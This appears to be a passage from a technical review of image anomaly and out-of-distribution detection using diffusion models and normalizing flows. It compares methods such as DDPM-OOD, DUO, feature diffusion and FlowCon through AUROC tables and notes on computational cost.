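To test an input, a detector adds noise, lets the model remove it, and measures how much the image has changed. The model uses what it learned in training to fill in whatever the noise hid. It can recover almost any image when there is very little noise, but from pure noise it produces a new image unrelated to the input. The amount of noise therefore acts as the bottleneck, and the user can vary it without retraining.

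Graham and colleagues avoid choosing one noise level by using a hundred:

1. Add noise to the image at each of 100 levels.
2. Denoise each noisy copy fully.
3. Compare each result with the original, once by squared pixel error and once by LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on a pretrained network's features.
4. Standardise each of the 200 measurements by its mean and spread on normal images, and average them.

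The table gives AUROCs in per cent from their tests. The single-level version starts a quarter of the way to pure noise.

| Trained on | Anomaly | Glow likelihood | Autoencoder | Diffusion, one level | Diffusion, 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.1 | 3.2 | 37.8 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 52.3 | 75.3 | 60.2 | 68.5 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 5.9 | 2.7 | 67.3 | 100 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.4 | 42.1 | 80.2 | 99.0 |
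| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 90.4 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 upside down | 50.5 | 50.1 | 54.2 | 63.2 |

The autoencoder fails on house numbers, just as likelihood does. Using many noise levels fixes this, but only the 100-level version uses LPIPS, so some of its gain over the single-level version may come from the pretrained features.

One image takes 5050 passes through the network, because one copy starts at each of the 100 denoising steps and a copy that starts at step k needs k passes (1 + 2 + … + 100).

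### When anomalies are easier to denoise

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that even a perfect denoiser can reconstruct anomalies better than normal data, so better training can't remove every failure of this method. In their example, normal data lie on two parallel sheets and anomalies lie halfway between them. In a one-dimensional version, normal values are −1 or 1, equally often, and every anomaly is 0. If adding noise of standard deviation σ gives a value y, the best guess of the original normal value is the average of −1 and 1 weighted by the probability of each given y, which equals tanh(y/σ²).

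| Noise σ | Mean squared error, normal | Mean squared error, anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 |

With heavy noise the denoiser can't tell which value it started from, so it guesses something near 0, which happens to be right for the anomalies. With light noise the ranking is correct. In general, for normal data P and anomalies Q,

average error on Q − average error on P = (U_Q − U_P) + M

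U_Q and U_P are the errors that a perfect denoiser for each distribution would make on its own data, and M is the mean squared difference between those two denoisers' outputs on noisy anomalies. M is never negative, so it can only help detection, but when anomalies are intrinsically easier to denoise than normal data, U_Q − U_P is negative and can outweigh M. This happens in the example with σ = 2, where U_Q is 0, U_P is 0.80 and M is 0.17. The formula resembles Kim and Yoon's identity for likelihood, with difficulty of denoising in place of entropy.

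DUO, the detector in this paper, combines reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive the denoiser is to small changes in its input. In the example, the denoiser's output changes fastest at y = 0, where the correct value is most uncertain, so sensitivity can detect an input that reconstruction error misses. To measure it, Javid and colleagues nudge the noisy image in 32 random directions, record how an intermediate layer responds, and add up the three strongest components of that response. They standardise this sum and the reconstruction error using normal images, then take a weighted average of the two. They choose the layer by checking how well it separates normal images from rotated and flipped copies, so the method needs no real anomalies.

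A flow's round-trip error also depends on how much the network magnifies a small disturbance, but in a flow the disturbance comes from rounding. A flow detector could instead disturb the latent vector deliberately and measure the response, so the score would depend much less on the number format. PRE's shift does something similar, but only in one direction and by an amount that depends on ‖z‖.

Javid and colleagues compared DUO with other detectors on all twelve ordered pairs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. The table shows six diffusion methods. DDPM-OOD is Graham and colleagues' method. LMD hides part of an image and has the model fill it in, while DiffPath examines the path from image to noise. GEPC checks how consistently the denoiser treats transformed images, and EigenScore estimates the denoiser's uncertainty.

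| Method | Average AUROC | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Passes per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 77.1 | 82.1 | 56.9 | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| DiffPath | 78.4 | 72.9 | 47.5 | 10 | 0.29 |
| GEPC | 78.4 | 75.0 | 42.7 | 16 | 0.15 |
| DDPM-OOD | 81.7 | 94.4 | 46.2 | 350 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 83.8 | 81.0 | 64.2 | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| DUO | 89.7 | 98.6 | 65.7 | 197 | 0.28 |

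DUO has the best average and is among the fastest, because its 32 nudges can run in parallel. But it does poorly on some tests. A version trained on CIFAR-100 scored only 54.4% on celebrity faces, where DiffPath scored 88.7%. The DDPM-OOD row is harder to interpret because it uses 350 passes, far fewer than the 5050 in the original method.

### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

Much of a photograph's pixel detail has little to do with its subject, so a pixel-based detector mostly models detail that may not matter. Yang and colleagues applied the whole procedure to learned features instead. They represent each image as 720 numbers taken from five stages of a network pretrained on ImageNet. A small diffusion model adds noise to these numbers and removes it, and the score is the loss of cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed features.

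With CIFAR-10 as normal data, this method averaged 99.7% over seven anomaly datasets, compared with 78.2% for pixel diffusion. It processed about 1000 images a second, while pixel diffusion processed 11. An autoencoder applied to the same features averaged only 81.2%, and 57.7% on house numbers, so the pretrained features can't fully explain the result.

The pretrained encoder gives the method a large advantage over pixel models, because it was trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs while the pixel models were trained only on CIFAR-10. A comparison with classifier-based scores on the same pretrained architecture is fairer. Across six anomaly datasets, including house numbers, the best classifier-based score averaged 97.4% for CIFAR-10 and 83.7% for CIFAR-100, while feature diffusion reached 99.3% and 97.2%.

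Detection still depends on the noise level. It was poor after only one of the 100 noise steps, best between about three and ten, and worse beyond that. Yang and colleagues measured this on the test anomalies, which a developer would not have when choosing the noise level.

### Unfamiliar actions in reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making policy only from a fixed log of past behaviour. The learned value function tends to overrate actions missing from the log, so many methods penalise unfamiliar actions. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) detect them with diffusion models. One model learns which actions the log contains in each state, and another learns which states it contains. The detector adds noise to an action, denoises it in a single pass, and flags it if the error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the log.

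When an action is flagged, DOSER predicts the next state. It penalises the action only if that state is also unfamiliar or has a lower value than the one the best familiar action would lead to. It gives other flagged actions a bonus.

On nine simulated walking and running tasks, DOSER averaged 93.2, slightly ahead of 93.0 for the best earlier method. Wang and colleagues found that diffusion separated familiar from unfamiliar actions better than a variational autoencoder in every dataset they tried, but the better detector by itself seems to have made little difference to the final scores. In an ablation with a uniform penalty on every flagged action, DOSER averaged 91.6, compared with 91.4 for SVR, an older method that uses a variational autoencoder to decide which actions to penalise, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

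### Flows on a classifier's features

A flow trained on pixels can get a high likelihood by predicting each pixel from its neighbours. Features near the end of a classifier have no such neighbours and describe what the image shows more than how smooth it is. Kirichenko and colleagues had already noticed that flows on deep features depend less on pixel correlations.

Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, tested this at larger scale. They took the features from the last layer before the class scores, scaled each feature vector to length 1, and trained a small Glow on them without labels, treating inputs with low density as anomalies. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the AUROC was 96.1% on house numbers, 93.2% on celebrity faces and 85.9% on CIFAR-100. Glow trained on pixels scores around 6% on house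 numbers.

The results on ImageNet were mixed. ReAct, the method compared in the table, clips a classifier's largest activations and then computes a score from the classifier's class outputs.

| Classifier | Score | Textures | iNaturalist | SUN | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Flow | 98.2 | 81.8 | 78.6 | 72.5 |
| ResNet50 | ReAct | 90.4 | 96.4 | 94.4 | 91.9 |
| Swin-T | Flow | 92.9 | 92.2 | 82.0 | 77.0 |
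| Swin-T | ReAct | 85.5 | 90.0 | 81.5 | 79.3 |

The flow is much better on close-up textures, which look least like ImageNet photographs. On plants, animals and scenes, it is much worse with one classifier and about equal with the other, so the choice of features matters more than the flow.

Learned features reduce the likelihood problem but don't eliminate it. Cook and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data because longer training made detection worse. One flow's AUROC fell from 96.1% after the first pass to 84.4% after a thousand, while the likelihood of anomalies rose along with that of normal images. Scaling the feature vectors to length 1 may be partly responsible. It places these vectors of 512 numbers on a 511-dimensional sphere, where an ordinary flow can raise its density without limit. Anomalies are scaled the same way, so their density would rise too.

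*FlowCon* (Aathreya and Canavan, 2024) uses class labels to shape the latent space. Its training objective combines likelihood with a contrastive term, which pulls the latent distributions of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. At test time, an input's score is its highest density under any class. FlowCon needs one flow, whereas an earlier method trained a separate flow for every class and layer, which comes to 400 for CIFAR-100 with a ResNet18 classifier.

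With ResNet18 features from CIFAR-10, FlowCon averaged 97.2% on six anomaly datasets and scored 94.0% on CIFAR-100. Cook and colleagues scored 85.9% on the same pair of datasets with the same kind of classifier. The top-class-probability baseline was nearly equal in the two papers (86.5% and 85.9%), so labels probably account for much of the difference between FlowCon's result and theirs. FlowCon did worse with a WideResNet classifier, which provides 128 features instead of 512. Trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, it scored 67.0%, compared with 74.3% for a simple score based on the class outputs.

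It was also sensitive to the weight of the likelihood term. With WideResNet features from CIFAR-100, a weight of 0.07 gave 83.6%, but 0.05 and 0.3 gave about 76%. Such a narrow peak would be hard to find without sample anomalies.

Newer work applies flows to learned features in other fields. *Learning What's Real* (2026) fits flows to learned features of about 100,000 galaxies and lists those with the lowest likelihood as candidates for a closer look. In factory inspection, *PatchFlow* (2026) points out that the pretrained networks supplying the features were usually trained on images unlike industrial ones, and that the flows in common use are slow and computationally demanding.

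*ReFP-AD* (Lendering, Akdag and colleagues, 2026) also uses factory images, but its flow doesn't produce the final score. The flow transforms features from DINOv2, a large vision network trained without labels, so that their distribution is close to Gaussian, and a second model scores the result. The system detected defective items with AUROCs of 98.6% and 97.3% on two collections of product photographs. The length of the transformed vector, which is the quantity used in the shell test, was already a strong baseline. These results are for small scratches and dents on known products, so they aren't comparable with results on CIFAR-10.

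### Would a flow's reconstruction error work on features?

None of these feature-based flows scores inputs by round-trip or projection error. Lendering and colleagues describe a linear method, SubspaceAD, that uses something close to projection error. It fits a flat surface to DINOv2 features and flags those the surface reconstructs poorly. A manifold-learning flow would replace the flat surface with a curved one.

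Features might suit such a flow better than pixels do, because they discard much of the detail that swamps projection error on photographs. But when Cook and colleagues plotted their CIFAR-10 features in two dimensions, they saw ten clusters, one per class. A single connected surface would have to bridge the gaps between these clusters, which would create the same blind spots as for handwritten digits.

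Round-trip error is harder to predict. A small flow on 512 features has fewer layers than a 96-step Glow on pixels, so rounding errors have less chance to grow and might be tiny for all inputs. Training for a single pass over the data would also leave the inverse less stable, even near normal data.

It isn't clear whether anyone has applied either error to the activations of a language model. The flow in *Not All Inputs Are Valid* (2026) comes fairly close. It learns the distribution of sentence-level features from written queries to a video search system, so that the system can detect queries it shouldn't try to answer. But it is trained by maximising likelihood, without reconstruction.

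### What each method needs

A fast inverse matters only for flows that score inputs by reconstruction. Computing a density takes one forward pass, and diffusion models reconstruct the input without computing an inverse. In the table, "passes" means the number of passes through the main networks for one input.

| Method | Class labels | Sample anomalies | Passes | Fast inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
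| Autoencoder | No | Useful for choosing the bottleneck | 1 encoder, 1 decoder | No |
| READ | Yes | Uses artificial ones for tuning | Autoencoder, plus several through the classifier | No |
| Pixel diffusion, Graham and colleagues | No | No | 5050 | No |
| DUO | No | No | 197 | No |
| Feature diffusion, Yang and colleagues | Only to pretrain the encoder | Useful for choosing the noise | 1 encoder, a few through a small denoiser | No |
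| Feature flow, Cook and colleagues | Only to train the classifier | No | 1 classifier, 1 flow | No |
| FlowCon | Yes | Useful for choosing the loss weight | 1 classifier, 1 flow | No |
| PRE | No | A few, to choose λ | 1 forward, 1 inverse | Yes |
| Projection error | No | Useful for choosing the dimension | 1 forward, 1 inverse | Yes |

Glow's inverse takes about as much computation as its forward pass, so PRE needs far less at test time than pixel diffusion. A TarFlow would lose much of that advantage because its inverse works patch by patch.

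### Which method leads?

For natural shift, DUO has the best average in the largest recent comparison of detectors that learn only from unlabelled normal data. That comparison, from November 2026, leaves out every method that uses class labels or an ImageNet encoder. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the pair on which most papers report a result, DUO scores 98.6%, feature diffusion 98.9% and pixel diffusion 97.9% in its inventors' test. Differences this small mean little when the results come from different laboratories. The top-class-probability baseline scores 88.6% on this pair in Cook and colleagues' paper and 94.5% in Yang and colleagues', because the classifiers differ. WAIC scores 6.0% in Graham and colleagues' tests and 76.0% in Javid and colleagues'.

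None of these comparisons includes PRE, although Javid and colleagues cite it. PRE's published 93.6% on celebrity faces with a CIFAR-10 flow is higher than DUO's 87.2%. But Osada and colleagues used 1024 images of each kind and their own cropping, so only a test on the same files could show which is better.

None of the tests of pixel diffusion, feature diffusion, DUO, feature density or FlowCon described here included adversarial examples, and good results on natural shift may not carry over to them. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5 in L2 distance, roughly 13 times as far as PGD can with a budget of 2/256. Most of the change from denoising would therefore be redrawn detail, and the attack would add little to it. The autoencoder in the PRE tests was near chance on weak attacks, probably for a similar reason.

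Feature-based detectors have the opposite problem. A small attack can move the features a long way, which is how it fools the classifier, but it moves them towards another class. If they land in the middle of that class's cluster, their density score will be normal, and FlowCon would not flag them because it uses the highest density under any class.
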